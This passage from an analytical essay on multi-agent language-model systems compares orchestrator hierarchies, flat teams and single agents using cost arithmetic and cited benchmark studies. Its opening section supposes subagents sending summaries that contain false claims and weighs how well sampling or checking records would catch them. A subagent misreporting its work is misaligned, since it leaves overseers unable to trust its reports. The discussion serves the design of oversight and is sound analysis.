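Every remedy that adds material to read uses some of the attention that the hierarchy was meant to save. Suppose an orchestrator has a context window of 1 million tokens and ten subagents, each of which produces a record of 100,000 tokens and a summary of 2,000. One summary contains a false claim that the orchestrator would find by checking it against that subagent's record.

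| What the orchestrator reads | Tokens | Share of its window | Chance that it reads the record behind the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten full records | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Ten summaries | 20,000 | 2% | 0% |
| Ten summaries and one record chosen at random | 120,000 | 12% | 10% |

Reading the full records is impossible in practice because they leave no room in the context for the user's request or an answer. Adding one sampled record to the summaries multiplies the reading by six and has only a one in ten chance of exposing the false claim. A model ordinarily processes its whole context again at each step, so over 20 further steps it would process 400,000 tokens with the summaries alone and 2.4 million with one record added, although caching can make the repeats cheaper.

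Sampling looks better when false reports are common. If five of the ten claims are false, checking one record has an even chance of exposing a false claim. Copies of the same model doing similar jobs probably make similar errors, which makes them poor at checking one another but also makes one record a good guide to the rest. Sampling also deters people, because they can't know whose work the inspector will choose, but it won't deter a subagent unless the developer has trained it to expect checks.

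An orchestrator could instead send ten new subagents to check the records and return 200 tokens each. It would read only 22,000 tokens, but the whole system would read another million, and the orchestrator would have ten more reports to trust. Ordinary software can check some claims using far fewer tokens. A program like the one that tracked which files Smyth's agents had read could attach a list of unread files to every report, adding a few dozen tokens.

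### Fewer tiers and wider spans

Removing a tier removes the loss at one handoff, whatever its cause. In Williamson's model, this gain has to outweigh the weaker supervision that comes with a wider span. For an orchestrator, the main drawback of a wide span is the extra reading. With 100 subagents reporting directly, it reads 200,000 tokens of summaries, a fifth of its context window. With ten middle agents that each condense ten reports, it reads only 20,000, but every finding passes through two reports. If each report keeps 89 per cent of the facts, as GPT-6.1 Sol's notes did, 89 per cent of the findings reach the orchestrator without the middle tier and 79 per cent with it.

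The flat arrangement has a less visible drawback, because models can neglect instructions when their context is long. Anchan and Sen had gpt-oss-20b solve arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Its arithmetic hardly changed, but 25.5 per cent of its responses lacked the answer line its instructions requested, compared with none when the context was short. An orchestrator that reads 100 reports may therefore interpret them all correctly and still fail to apply a condition the user set at the start.

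The flattest arrangement is a single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) argues for it using the data processing inequality, which guarantees that an agent that uses the full context perfectly does at least as well as a team working from messages about that context. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

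Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. The table gives the relative change in success for two of the team types, subagents under an orchestrator and separate agents whose results were simply joined in a final step.

| Benchmark | Single agent's success | With an orchestrator | Separate agents |
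|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The average change across all the teams was −0.3 per cent. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. In the planning task, each step depends on the last, and the orchestrator assigned agents to look up things that a single agent could see at once. Teams with an orchestrator took 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, and achieved about a third as many successes per token.

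The orchestrator partly justified its overhead by catching mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and agents under an orchestrator by a factor of 4.4. These figures come from an analysis of the agents' records and are easy to misread as increases in task failure. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of at most about 1.3.

The researchers also derive two rules of thumb. Extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks, and beyond three or four agents, each has too little budget left to reason well. Single agents score below that threshold on command-line tasks, yet the orchestrator made the results much worse. The statistical term behind the threshold also weakened when the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks. The limit on team size depends on a budget that averaged 4,800 reasoning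 tokens for the whole team, and even with that budget one model in their tests did best with seven agents.

Kim's team matched budgets, but many studies don't. A team of five makes at least five calls to a model, so it should be compared with one model that answers five times and takes a vote. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed data from Choi and colleagues in which a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent and a vote over five separate answers 74.7 per cent. Across nine published studies, teams beat a single answer in 123 results, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling. Teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched baselines. That average is weak evidence about multi-agent systems in general, because six of the nine studies were sceptical audits. Most of the tasks were also short enough to fit in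 one context window.

Anchan and Sen tested a longer task, in which gpt-oss-20b kept the running balance of an account. Some transactions cancelled earlier ones, which they identified only by number, so the agent needed information from several steps back. In one arrangement, a single agent handled every transaction in one conversation. In the other, each agent handled five transactions and passed the next agent a note of up to about 300 tokens.

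| Transactions | Single agent's final balance correct | Chain's final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain won despite its handoffs because the single agent's error rate per transaction rose from 2.7 per cent with less than 2,000 tokens of context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. At 100 transactions, the single agent also processed 2.0 million input tokens, compared with 0.2 million for the chain. This was one small model on one artificial task, and a 10 per cent success rate is of little use. Anchan and Sen's measurements predict that the single agent would win below about ten transactions, but they didn't test ledgers that short.

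Their model also gives a rule for how much work to hand to each agent. Let h be the loss at a handoff, which for small values is roughly the chance that it spoils the task, and let g be the amount by which each extra transaction in the context raises the chance of an error. If each agent handles m transactions, the growing context costs about gm/2 per transaction and the handoff costs h/m. Their sum is smallest when

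m = √(2h/g)

With the measured h of 0.036 and a g of about 0.0032, the best assignment length is just under five transactions, though the estimate of h is so uncertain that its interval includes zero. Notes averaging 255 tokens lost about a fifth as much as notes averaging 137. If that difference is real, then by the formula the longer notes would make it worthwhile to change agents more than twice as often.
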